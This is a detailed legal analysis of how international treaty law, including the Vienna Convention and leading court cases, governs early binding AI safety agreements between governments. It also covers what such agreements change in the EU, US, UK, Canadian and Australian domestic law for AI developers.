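| China | A representative of the state, the government or a department | The legislature's Standing Committee for treaties and important agreements, otherwise the State Council or the department | No, though a treaty that conflicts with existing law needs the Standing Committee's approval |

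## What other states can hold a signatory to

If a government signs a binding AI agreement before it has a domestic law to carry it out, the other parties can still insist that it keep the agreement. Under international law, lacking that law is no excuse for breaking it. It matters more if the person who signed had no authority to do so, but even this rarely frees the government from the agreement unless the other parties had no good reason to believe that person spoke for the state.

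Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea and China have joined it. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

### Who speaks for a state

Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to any treaty without showing a document granting full powers. An ambassador can agree the wording of a treaty with the country where they are posted, but needs full powers to commit the state to it. Everyone else, including an AI minister or the director of an AI institute, also needs full powers, unless the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states meant to do without them. If two governments let their institute directors sign short binding agreements without full powers for several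 years, each would find it hard to object to the next one on that ground.

Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission's 1966 commentary on the draft convention gives the example of a delegate who signed a 1951 convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although only Norway had authorised him. The convention required ratification, and Sweden's later ratification cured the defect. According to the commentary, a state can also confirm an unauthorised act by its conduct, such as relying on the treaty. A government that discovers such a signature should therefore disown it quickly and in writing, and claim no benefits under the text in the meantime.

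### Between signature and ratification

A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification does not yet have to carry it out. Article 18 only requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Suppose 20 governments sign a treaty requiring them to keep the weights of certain dangerous models secret. A signatory that had not yet ratified would not breach Article 18 by failing to pass a secrecy law, but it would almost certainly do so by publishing the weights, because nobody could make them secret again.

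This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. In May 2002, for example, the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute President Bill Clinton had signed. The United States took on the same limited duty when it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a later administration can end it the same way. Article 18 also covers a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, as long as its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

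### No excuse in domestic law

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents a party from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. Suppose Canada departed from its usual policy of legislating first and ratified a treaty with Britain on compulsory AI testing, and Parliament then rejected the testing bill. Canada would be in breach as soon as the duty to test took effect. It could not excuse the breach by arguing that the cabinet had tried to pass the bill, or that part of the subject fell under provincial jurisdiction.

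Britain could ask Canada to comply and to compensate it for any loss it could prove. If the breach were serious enough to count as material, Britain could also suspend its own obligations under the treaty. It would probably need an arbitration clause to get a ruling, because both countries exclude disputes with other Commonwealth members from their acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. If the other party were the EU, the Court could not hear the case, because only states can be parties to its cases.

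### When a breach of treaty-making rules is an excuse

Article 46 makes an exception to Article 27 for a state whose representative agreed to a treaty in violation of its internal law. The state can treat its consent as invalid only if the violation was manifest and broke a rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties. A violation is manifest if it would be "objectively evident" to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice.

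The lack of an AI statute does not meet even the first of these conditions. A law requiring developers to test their models does not determine who may make treaties, so a government without such a law can't use Article 46 to escape a promise to make testing compulsory.

Lawyers argued for decades about whether a treaty made in breach of a state's constitution should be valid. Some thought it should not, since otherwise a government could promise foreigners what its own parliament had refused. Others replied that invalidating such treaties would force every foreign ministry to become an expert in other countries' constitutions, and would let a state use a doubtful reading of its own constitution to leave a treaty it regretted. Article 46 mostly protects the foreign partner. This seems the better rule for AI agreements, because a government can check its own law far more easily than its partner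 can.

The leading case is Cameroon v Nigeria, a dispute over land and sea boundaries decided by the International Court of Justice (2002). On 1 June 1975, the two countries' heads of state, Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon and Yakubu Gowon of Nigeria, signed a declaration in Maroua, Cameroon, extending the maritime boundary. Nigerian officers overthrew Gowon the following month. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council had never ratified it, as Nigeria's constitution required.

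Nigeria had to show that Cameroon should have noticed the problem. Its lawyers argued that states normally follow constitutional changes in neighbouring countries, and that few changes matter more than a limit on the power to make treaties. They also cited an August 1974 letter in which Gowon told Ahidjo that the views of a joint boundary commission "must be subject to the agreement of the two Governments".

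The Court rejected these arguments. It accepted that rules on authority to sign treaties are of fundamental importance. But a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest "unless at least properly publicized", especially since heads of state can represent their countries without full powers. The Court also held that states have no general legal duty to keep track of each other's constitutional changes. Gowon's letter was not a specific warning, because it went on to say the two leaders could decide together. And in July 1975 the two countries had corrected an error in the declaration, which showed that both regarded it as valid. Nigeria did not claim to have contested it before 1977.

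The Court described publicity as a minimum, so publishing a constitution may not always be enough. Every foreign ministry knows, for example, that the US Senate must consent to treaties, but also that presidents make most binding international agreements without its consent. If a president signed an agreement on compulsory testing that took effect at once, Britain could reasonably assume that the president had some other legal authority for it. The American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement suggested that a president's lack of authority might be manifest if he made an agreement as important as the UN Charter or the North Atlantic Treaty without the Senate's consent. A treaty limiting how powerful AI systems may become could perhaps be that important, but an agreement to exchange test results would not.

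A government that wants other states to respect its domestic limits on treaty-making should announce them. Colombia did this in 2009 when it joined a parallel convention on treaties involving international organisations. Under its declaration, recorded in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), Colombia's representative can accept a treaty only after Congress has approved it and the Constitutional Court has reviewed it. If a Colombian minister skipped both steps, a foreign partner would find it much harder than Cameroon did to claim it did not know they were required.

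### Countries that did not sign

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept any obligation expressly in writing. A British-Canadian treaty could therefore require both governments to test every frontier model sold in their countries, but it could not require the US government to make OpenAI cooperate. If Canada then passed a testing law, OpenAI would have to obey it to sell in Canada, but the United States would still have no obligation to Canada under the treaty.

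For the same reason, if the governments that joined the Call for Control turned it into a treaty, they could not hold the absent states to it. A treaty rule can bind outsiders by becoming customary law, but AI safety commitments are too recent and too varied for that.

### The rules for the EU

The 1986 convention adapts these rules to international organisations. Under its version of Article 27, an organisation cannot excuse a breach by citing its own rules, which for the EU would include the division of powers between the Council and the Commission. Article 46 keeps the same narrow exception. Article 7 is stricter than its counterpart for states, because no office-holder can represent an organisation automatically. A representative needs full powers, unless the circumstances show that the parties meant to accept the representative without them, in accordance with the organisation's rules.

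The convention is still not in force. It needs 35 states to join, and organisations do not count. The status list in the United Nations' *Convention de Vienne sur le droit des traités entre États et organisations* (1986) has 45 parties, 33 of them states. The United Kingdom and Australia have joined. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed but never ratified, and the list does not include the EU, Canada or China. The page *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties between States and International Organizations* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows no new party since Portugal in July 2021.

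A lawyer can still use most of the convention, because many of its rules restate customary law that binds the EU anyway. The EU's judges used its definition of a treaty in 1994, when even fewer states had joined. But relying on every detail of its wording would be unwise.

The convention deliberately leaves open whether a treaty made by an organisation binds its members towards outsiders. Bulgaria declared in 1988 that members have obligations only if they agree in advance in each case. Article 216(2) TFEU makes the EU's agreements binding on its member states, but they owe this duty to the EU. If a German authority failed to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention, a foreign party should therefore complain to the EU, which would have to take the matter up with Germany.

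### After the EU's judges rule against an agreement

The European Commission's 1991 competition agreement with the United States stayed in force even after the EU's top court ruled that the Commission had no power to conclude it. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, France v Commission, case C-327/91* (1994) declared void only the Commission's act of concluding the agreement, not the agreement itself. Tesauro, who advised the judges, had noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro delivered on 16 December 1993* (1993) that the international problem would be the same whether the Court annulled the agreement or the act that concluded it.

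Two months later, the *Commission communication to the Council concerning cooperation with the United States* (1994) confirmed that the agreement was still valid in international law. Citing Article 46, the European Commission argued that its lack of power could not have been manifest, because the Court had needed nearly three years of proceedings to establish it. The argument is sensible, but the length of the proceedings is slightly beside the point, because Article 46 concerns what the Americans could have noticed in 1991. Still, if the Commission's own lawyers thought it had the power, American officials could hardly have been expected to know that it did not.

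The two sides had used the agreement throughout the case. Between its signature and the judgment, the Commission sent the US authorities 61 notifications, mostly about mergers, and received 112. After the judgment, the EU could have ended the agreement at 60 days' notice. Instead, the Council of the European Union's *Decision of the Council and the Commission of 10 April 1995* (1995) approved it with effect from 23 September 1991, the day of its signature, so the agreement with the US continued without a gap even though the EU's original act was invalid.

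A case about airline passenger data ended less smoothly. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required airlines to let its border agency access their booking records. Airlines flying from Europe risked American penalties if they refused and might break European data protection law if they agreed. In May 2004, the Commission decided that the agency protected the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement giving the agency access. The European Parliament had already asked the Court for an opinion on the agreement, but the Council approved it without waiting for the opinion. The Parliament then withdrew its request and challenged both decisions.

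In May 2006, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* annulled both decisions. The EU had relied on its power over the internal market, now in Article 114 TFEU, and on a data protection directive. But the transfers were for public security, which the directive excluded. An AI agreement could fail for a similar reason if the EU presented it as a market measure but its real effect was to send cloud companies' records to foreign security agencies.

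The agreement stayed in force for four months after the judgment. Either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and the Court held that the Community could not cite its own law to justify breaking it during the notice period. The Court therefore kept the Commission's data protection decision in effect until 30 September 2006 at the latest. Otherwise, airlines would again have had to choose between European law and an agreement that was still binding.

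The European Commission's *Termination of the Agreement between the European Community and the United States* (2006) recommended giving notice, and the EU did so on 3 July. On 27 September, the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 7/2006* (2006), from the EU's data protection authorities, warned that transfers after 30 September would have no legal basis in European law. The agreement ended on that date, before negotiators had finished its replacement. They reached a new text on 6 October, this time under the EU's powers over police and criminal justice.

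The interruption probably weakened Europe's bargaining position. An American letter accompanying the new agreement allowed wider sharing of the data among counterterrorism agencies and set out when officials could obtain records more than 72 hours before a flight. According to the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2006), the new text gave passengers equivalent protection. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, argued in *EU-USA* (2006) that Washington had used the court case to obtain significant changes. American law on information-sharing had changed since 2004, so the United States might have asked for these terms anyway. But the EU had only weeks to negotiate, which it could have avoided by waiting for the opinion in 2004.

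### When a non-binding promise still has consequences

Governments can also legally bind themselves through public statements, without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and several ministers announced that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of December 1974, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France, so there was no longer a dispute to decide.

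According to the Court, a statement of this kind can bind a state without a reply or a promise in return. The state must have intended to accept a legal obligation, and judges should read its words narrowly when they limit its freedom to act. Some lawyers doubted that France, which did not take part in the hearings, had intended to accept a legal obligation.

The Court has since been more cautious about treating a government's statements as binding. In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his government would accept a commission's ruling on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The Court held in 1986 that this was not a binding promise, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary binding agreement. Two governments that make an AI commitment to each other could usually make such an agreement too.

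An AI minister could also, in principle, make a binding statement. In a 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice accepted that ministers with technical portfolios may sometimes bind their states on matters within their responsibilities. It found that a statement by Rwanda's justice minister did not bind Rwanda because it was too general and gave no precise timetable.

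Suppose Mark Carney, speaking at the UN General Assembly, promised all other states that Canada would not allow the sale of any frontier model its institute had not tested. Other states would have a serious argument that the promise bound Canada, because a head of government had made it publicly and in definite terms. If he told Canadian voters that he planned to introduce compulsory testing, he would only be announcing domestic policy. Scott Bessent's two versions of the US-China understanding on military AI are even weaker evidence of an obligation, because he was describing a past conversation and a court could not tell which version to apply.

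Estoppel is harder to establish. It stops a state from going back on a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment. In 2018 Bolivia argued before the International Court of Justice that Chile's repeated statements about negotiating Bolivian access to the sea had created a duty to negotiate. The Court rejected the claim because Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not accepted an obligation to do so, and Bolivia had not shown that it relied on those statements to its detriment.

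An AI institute could have better evidence of reliance. For example, the British institute might close its own biological testing programme after Canada repeatedly promised to supply the results of Canadian tests. If Canada then stopped sending them, Britain could show a real loss. But if the promises were in a memorandum with a clause denying any legal effect, like Canada's with Australia, British officials could hardly claim they had relied on a legal promise.

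The political consequences are more predictable. Britain could stop sending its test results to Canada, reduce staff exchanges or leave Canada out of the next joint exercise. It could do any of this without going to court, and without breaching any obligation if its own promises were also non-binding. For agencies that depend on each other's information, the risk of losing access may be a stronger reason to keep a promise than the small chance of a lawsuit.

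### If the head of an AI institute signs without authority

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the director of Australia's AI institute and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, sign an agreement on reporting incidents. Each government "shall notify" the other within 24 hours of learning that a frontier model has caused serious harm. The agreement enters into force on signature. Narayan has full powers from the Foreign Office, but the director has none, and the Australian foreign ministry's treaty lawyers have never seen the text.

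On these facts, nobody has an obligation on 1 March. The director cannot represent Australia under Article 7, so the signature has no legal effect under Article 8. The institute cannot take Australia's place as a party because it is part of a government department. Britain has no obligation either, since an agreement needs at least two parties. Article 46 does not apply, because it covers only cases where someone who could represent the state has agreed to the treaty.

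Britain's best reply would be that the circumstances showed an intention to do without full powers. The director's job title and a photograph would not be enough to show this, but the argument would be fairly persuasive if Australia's foreign minister had stood beside the director at the ceremony and announced that the country now had a binding agreement.

Suppose instead that the foreign minister learns of the agreement later and writes to London on 10 April to confirm it. Australia then has the duty from 10 April at the latest, but Article 8 does not specify whether confirmation applies to earlier events. If a model caused serious harm on 20 March, the two governments could disagree about whether Australia should have reported it. The letter should therefore give a starting date, as the EU's decision of 1995 did. Australia might also confirm the agreement by conduct if its foreign ministry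 knowingly let officials demand British reports under it for six months. Reports from the institute alone would be weaker evidence of confirmation, because institutes can share information voluntarily.

Other changes to the facts would also alter the result:

| If | Then |
| --- | --- |
| the director had full powers | the agreement binds both countries from 1 March |
| the Australian prime minister signed without first tabling the text in parliament | the agreement binds both countries from 1 March, because tabling is only a policy |
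| the director had full powers but secret instructions to refuse the 24-hour deadline | the agreement binds both countries from 1 March, unless Australia told Britain about the restriction before signature (Article 47) |
| both signatories had full powers but the text required ratification | both countries have only the limited duty in Article 18 until they ratify |
| the text included the disclaimer from Australia's model memorandum | neither country has an obligation under international law |

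The lack of an Australian AI statute makes little difference to this agreement once it is binding. The government has to report only what it learns, and it can do so without a new law unless confidentiality rules prevent it. If each government had instead promised to make developers report every incident to it, Australia would need a law to compel them, and under Article 27 it could not use the absence of that law as an excuse.

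If the head of the European AI Office had signed for the EU, the position would be almost the reverse. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Office, but the head of the Office would not have the power to make the agreement. Britain could cite the 1991 competition agreement, but a Commission vice-president signed that, when the limits of the Commission's power were still in dispute. The 1994 judgment has been public for more than thirty years, so Britain would now have a much weaker claim that it could not have known the signatory lacked the power. Britain should ask to see the Council's authorisation before signing.

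## What an early agreement changes in domestic law

The incident agreement between Britain and Australia would be easy to carry out, because only the two governments would have to do anything. Most AI safety commitments aim to change what companies do, and whether they succeed depends on each country's domestic law. A binding agreement can affect that law in four ways:

1. It gives the government duties towards the other parties. This happens automatically once the agreement is binding.
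2. It can give companies duties. This rarely happens without a further law.
3. It can limit later legislation. This is automatic in the EU, where agreements outrank ordinary laws. The British Parliament and the US Congress can still pass a law that breaks a treaty, though their country must answer to the other parties for it.
4. It can let a legislature pass a law that it previously had no power to pass. This can happen in the United States and Australia, but not in Canada.

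A non-binding arrangement normally has none of these effects.

### Using an EU agreement in court

Article 216(2) TFEU makes the EU's agreements binding on its institutions and member states. It doesn't mention companies or individuals, so the EU's judges have had to decide when private parties can rely on an agreement too.

The leading case is *Demirel* (1987). Demirel, a Turkish citizen, had come to Germany on a visitor's visa and stayed with her husband. When the town of Schwäbisch Gmünd ordered her to leave, she relied on the Community's association agreement with Turkey, which provided for free movement of workers in stages. The Court held that a provision applies directly only if it contains a clear and precise obligation that needs no further measure to take effect. Judges must also consider the agreement's wording, nature and purpose. The clauses Demirel cited only set out a programme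 for later decisions, so she could not use them to challenge the order.

A clause that forbids changes for the worse is more likely to pass the *Demirel* test. A protocol to the same agreement prohibited new restrictions on Turkish people setting up businesses, and in 2000 the Court held that individuals could rely on that prohibition. The headnote on Lexploria calls it a "standstill rule". An AI agreement in which each party "shall develop testing standards" would probably fail the test, because somebody still has to write the standards. A clause barring parties from lowering their existing testing requirements might pass.

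An agreement can occasionally give a private body duties as well. In 2003 Maros Kolpak, a Slovak handball goalkeeper, used the EU's agreement with Slovakia to challenge a German handball federation rule limiting the number of foreign players. The agreement already required equal working conditions, so the federation only had to stop discriminating. A duty to test frontier models, however, needs someone to specify the models, the tests and the penalties.

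Companies are more likely to use an agreement to challenge an EU law. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipowners argued that a directive was stricter than two international conventions allowed, because it made pollution from ships an offence if it resulted from serious negligence. The European Court of Justice held that judges can review EU legislation against an international agreement only if the agreement binds the EU and its nature and general logic allow such a review. Its provisions must also be unconditional and sufficiently precise.

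The Marpol convention on pollution from ships did not meet the first condition because the Community had not joined it, although all the member states had. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bound the Community, but it mainly balances the rights of states against one another, and shipowners have its freedoms only through the state whose flag their ships fly. The judges therefore left the directive in place without deciding whether it contradicted either convention. By the same reasoning, if all 27 member states joined an AI treaty but the EU did not, a developer probably could not use it to overturn part of the AI Act. Judges would still take the treaty into account when interpreting the Act.

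American airlines had slightly more success when they challenged a law that brought their flights into the EU's carbon trading scheme, although the European Court of Justice (2011) upheld the law. The Court explained that the parties to an agreement can decide what effect it has in their domestic law, and that courts decide only if the parties have not. It let the airlines rely on parts of the EU's aviation agreement with the United States, which gave airlines specific rights. They could not rely on the Kyoto Protocol, because it left its parties too much choice about how to meet their obligations.

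An AI agreement could resemble either text. A promise to reduce the risks of frontier models is like the Kyoto Protocol. If the EU and Canada instead agreed that a model that had passed a specified test in Toronto need not take it again in Europe, the clause would be more like the aviation agreement, and a developer could probably cite it against an authority that demanded a second test. Negotiators who don't want companies to use an agreement this way should say so in the text.

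### Could the EU now weaken the AI Act?

The EU is implementing the Council of Europe's AI convention entirely through existing legislation. Article 3 of the Council of the EU's decision concluding the convention requires implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, so the convention requires nothing more of a developer that complies with those laws. Article 3 also seems to rule out separate implementing laws in the member states.

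The convention gives duties to governments. Under the official text (Council of Europe, 2026), "each party" must apply the convention to its public authorities and deal with the risks that private companies create. For companies, a party can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations or take other suitable measures. The EU chose the first option and declared that it would do this through the AI Act. The declaration is a promise to the other parties, who could cite it against the EU if legislators later removed large parts of the Act.

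EU legislators could not lawfully weaken the AI Act below the convention's standard once the convention is in force for the EU, because it outranks the Act. Proving that they had done so would be difficult. For example, the convention requires testing before an AI system's first use, but only "where appropriate". A citizen who challenged a weaker AI Act in a national court would probably fail the *Intertanko* test, since a provision with that qualification is hardly unconditional.

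A member state might do better. In 1998 the Netherlands challenged a directive on biotechnology patents, partly under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. It lost in 2001, but the Court was willing to check whether the Community had kept its treaty obligations even if individuals could not rely on them. It is unclear how much of that ruling survives the stricter approach in *Intertanko*. Outside the EU, another party to the convention could complain without meeting either condition, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention the EU could not use its own legislation as an excuse.

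The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, and about ten weeks later a package of amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

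According to its recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softens some requirements in other areas. Companies previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Providers that judge that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk can register it with less information, though they must still document their reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The regulation also strengthens the Act by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The legislators maintain that the package does not reduce the protection the Act aims to provide.

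These changes probably do not breach the convention. It asks parties to encourage and promote digital skills, and the softer duty still does that. The delay is more troubling. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants in early 2027 will have to obey data protection and discrimination law, but not yet the Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight. Another party could fairly ask how the EU is applying the convention to such companies in the meantime. *Council of Europe AI Convention* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that two parliamentary committees considered the convention compatible with the Act, but this was in January, before the amendments.

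The EU can reasonably defend delaying its high-risk rules, because the convention lets parties vary their measures according to the risk and other laws already cover part of the subject. Its defence would be much weaker if it repealed the rules permanently without replacing them. The delay does not affect the testing duty for the most capable models, which is separate from the high-risk rules.

### Limits on member states before the EU signs

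An EU agreement can restrict the member states while it is still under negotiation. In December 1992 the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate an agreement on river and canal transport with central and eastern European countries. Luxembourg was already working on its own treaties with some of them. It signed one with Czechoslovakia that month and others with Romania and Poland over the next fifteen months, although the Commission had asked it to stop.

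In *Commission v Luxembourg* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled against Luxembourg even though it found that the Community did not have exclusive competence over the subject. Once the Council had authorised negotiations, member states had at least a duty of close cooperation, and Luxembourg had gone ahead with its own treaties without consulting the Commission. Luxembourg had offered to end those treaties when a Community agreement took effect, but this was not enough. The offer also placed little burden on Luxembourg, since the Community had still not concluded an agreement by the time of the judgment.

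*Commission v Sweden* (2010) went further. Sweden wanted a worldwide ban on PFOS, a toxic chemical used in firefighting foam, and asked the other member states to support adding it to the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. On 6 July 2005 a Council working party agreed to propose PFOS under a regional treaty once the Commission had suggested EU controls, but it postponed choosing chemicals for the Stockholm Convention. Eight days later, Sweden alone proposed adding PFOS to the Convention.

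A common position needs no particular form if its content can be proved. In the judgment on BAILII, the Court held that the governments had a common strategy, based partly on the cost of helping poorer countries comply, even though the Council had adopted no formal decision. It also held that Sweden had broken its duty to cooperate.

Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported Sweden. They argued that the duty to cooperate should not take away a power the member states still had, and the Netherlands added that Sweden could not be expected to wait indefinitely. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik make a similar criticism in *The Duty to Remain Silent*, arguing that the case law has turned a duty to make best efforts into a strict duty to refrain from acting.

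The criticism is persuasive where the EU has no plan and member states have to wait for one. It is less persuasive in Sweden's case, because the EU was also a party to the Stockholm Convention. If the other parties had accepted Sweden's proposal, the EU could have acquired a new obligation that it had decided not to seek yet. France's hypothetical treaty with Canada on runaway AI agents would not impose an obligation on the EU.

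Once the Council authorised EU negotiations on the same subject, France would have to consult the Commission before going any further with that treaty. This duty could also matter for the AI convention. If member states join the convention alongside the EU, and the EU does not get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, a German proposal to add frontier models could cause the same trouble as Sweden's did.

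### What happens to American state laws

The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but *Medellín v Texas* (2008) shows that this can have little effect in practice. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply.

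In Medellín v. Texas, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas did not have to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the government would act later, not as an instruction to American judges. It also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

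If the Senate approved an AI treaty in which the United States "undertakes to ensure" that developers test frontier models, a federal judge would probably find that OpenAI had no new duty until Congress passed a law. The Senate can approve a treaty meant to apply directly, but such a treaty has only the same rank as a federal statute, so Congress could override it in domestic law with a later statute.

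Executive agreements can displace state laws. In 1999 California required insurers doing business there to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The following year the United States agreed with Germany that a German foundation would compensate victims. The US government promised to try to persuade states to leave the matter to the foundation, but the agreement did not expressly override their laws. In *American Insurance Association v Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court still struck down California's law by five votes to four, because it conflicted with the president's policy of encouraging voluntary settlements.

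Suppose the president agreed with China to keep reports of serious AI incidents secret until both sides chose to publish them. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A developer could cite *Garamendi* and refuse to report, but California would have a good reply. Its law concerns the safety of companies operating there, and the developer could report in confidence without breaking the agreement. If the state wanted to publish the details of an incident in Shanghai, the president's objection would be much stronger.

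An agreement that tried to replace state frontier laws would have a weak legal basis. In *Medellín*, the Court treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow set of cases about settling claims, and AI testing does not involve settling claims. Congress has also considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Saxena reported that a draft AI package from June 2026 would have put a three-year block on state rules about how developers build models. None of the three main proposals then in Congress would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

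The administration already discourages state AI laws, though it cannot cancel them. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, explain that an executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge these laws and linked some federal funding to states' policies. In Utah, a bill on safety and transparency for AI developers passed a committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. An international agreement could give federal officials another argument against state laws, but developers would still have to follow those already in force. The September understanding with China only concerns contacts between governments, so it probably has no effect on state laws.

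### Treaties in British and Australian courts

British courts are stricter about treaties. In October 1985 the International Tin Council, an organisation governments had set up by treaty to support the price of tin, ran out of money while owing large sums to banks and metal traders. The creditors, including the broker J.H. Rayner, sued the British government and other members. The House of Lords rejected their claims in 1989. Parliament had not made the treaty part of domestic law, so the creditors could not use it to make the members pay.

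Under *Rayner*, ministers cannot use a treaty that Parliament has not put into law to make a company hand over a model, and the company cannot rely on the treaty against ministers. If Britain ratified a treaty that required testing but exempted models that had passed the same tests in Canada, Google DeepMind could not rely on the exemption until Parliament had legislated. The treaty might still affect how judges read a later statute, because British judges try to interpret unclear statutes consistently with the country's treaty obligations. They could therefore use a treaty that ministers had already ratified to interpret a vague definition of "frontier model" in a future AI Act.

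Australian courts start from the same rule, but in *Teoh* (1995) the High Court gave an unincorporated treaty a limited effect on officials. Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian man with a family in Australia, applied to stay there permanently, but officials refused because he had been convicted of heroin offences. Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes children's best interests a primary consideration, but had not put it into domestic law. The High Court held by four to one that ratification had created a legitimate expectation that officials would follow the convention. If they intended to depart from it, they had to give Teoh a chance to argue against doing so.

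Suppose Australia ratified a treaty requiring governments to consider independent test results before using AI in hospitals. Under *Teoh*, patients might be entitled to a hearing if the health department planned to ignore such results. The department could still ignore them after the hearing, and the company that supplied the system would have no new duty.

An adviser should not rely on even this limited expectation. Within weeks of the judgment, Australian ministers declared that ratifying a treaty creates no such expectation, and High Court judges have since criticised the idea that it does. It would also be very hard to base an expectation on the Australia-Canada memorandum, given its disclaimer.

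### When signing first creates the power to legislate

A government may also want to sign early because the agreement will allow it to pass a law it could not pass otherwise. This has happened in the United States and Australia.

In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal courts ruled that Congress had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that flew between Canada and the United States. Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing it. In *Missouri v Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, because Congress may pass laws necessary to carry out a valid treaty.

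This is less useful for AI because developers sell frontier models across state borders, so Congress can probably already require tests under its power over interstate commerce. The 1920 case also involved a treaty the Senate had approved, and it is uncertain whether an executive agreement would have the same effect. In a 2014 case about a woman who had spread chemicals on her rival's door and car, three justices wanted to limit the doctrine. The majority avoided the question by ruling that the law on chemical weapons did not cover what she had done.

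An early agreement can be more useful in Australia, where treaty duties can support federal laws that parliament might otherwise have no power to pass. In 1982 the Tasmanian government was building a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness that had just been added to the World Heritage List. The federal parliament had no general power over land use in Tasmania, but it passed a law in 1983 to stop the dam, relying partly on its power over external affairs and Australia's duties under the World Heritage Convention. The High Court upheld the main parts of the ban by four votes to three in the *Tasmanian Dam* case.

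The dissenting judges feared that the federal government could take over almost any state subject by finding a treaty about it. The High Court has since required the law to be suitable for carrying out the treaty, and the treaty to be specific enough about what governments are to do. An agreement to "promote safe AI" would therefore probably add very little to federal power. A treaty that named the models and tests could support a federal testing law covering state universities and individual researchers, whom the parliament's existing power over companies might not reach. Ministers who hope to use a treaty this way should make it binding and detailed.

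Canada took the opposite approach in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. Two years earlier, its parliament had passed three laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry out international conventions. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, ruled that these subjects belonged to the provinces, even when a treaty covered them. Otherwise the federal government could have taken powers from the provinces by making agreements with other countries.

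A federal law requiring tests of frontier models might still be valid in Canada under another power, such as the criminal law power. But if Canada ratified a treaty requiring every employer to test AI hiring software for bias, Ottawa would depend on ten provincial legislatures to keep much of its promise, because most employment law is provincial. The Canadian rule protects the provinces better than the Australian one, but it makes Canada a less certain treaty partner. A foreign government should ask before signing whether the provinces have agreed.

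The EU is closer to Canada on this point, because under the principle of conferral an agreement cannot supply a missing power to legislate.

### What a developer has to do the day after signature

Suppose all these governments sign an agreement in which each "shall ensure" that developers test every frontier model before release. For simplicity, suppose also that the necessary approvals are already in place and the agreement binds them all as soon as they sign. The table shows what a developer would have to do the next day.

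| | Duties on Tuesday | What a new duty would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Keep testing models with systemic risk under the AI Act | An amendment to the Act if the agreement requires more, such as independent tests |
| United States | Nothing new, but state frontier laws still apply | An act of Congress, or further state laws |
| United Kingdom | Nothing new, and testing by the AI Security Institute remains voluntary | An Act of Parliament |
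| Canada | Nothing new | A federal law, and provincial laws for provincial subjects |
| Australia | Nothing new | A federal law, which the agreement could help to support |
| South Korea | Keep following the AI Framework Act, including its weak duty on verification | Probably an amendment to the Act, although the treaty has the force of law |
| China | Keep following existing rules, which require security assessments for many public chatbots | Probably new legislation or regulations, since the constitution does not say whether treaties apply directly |

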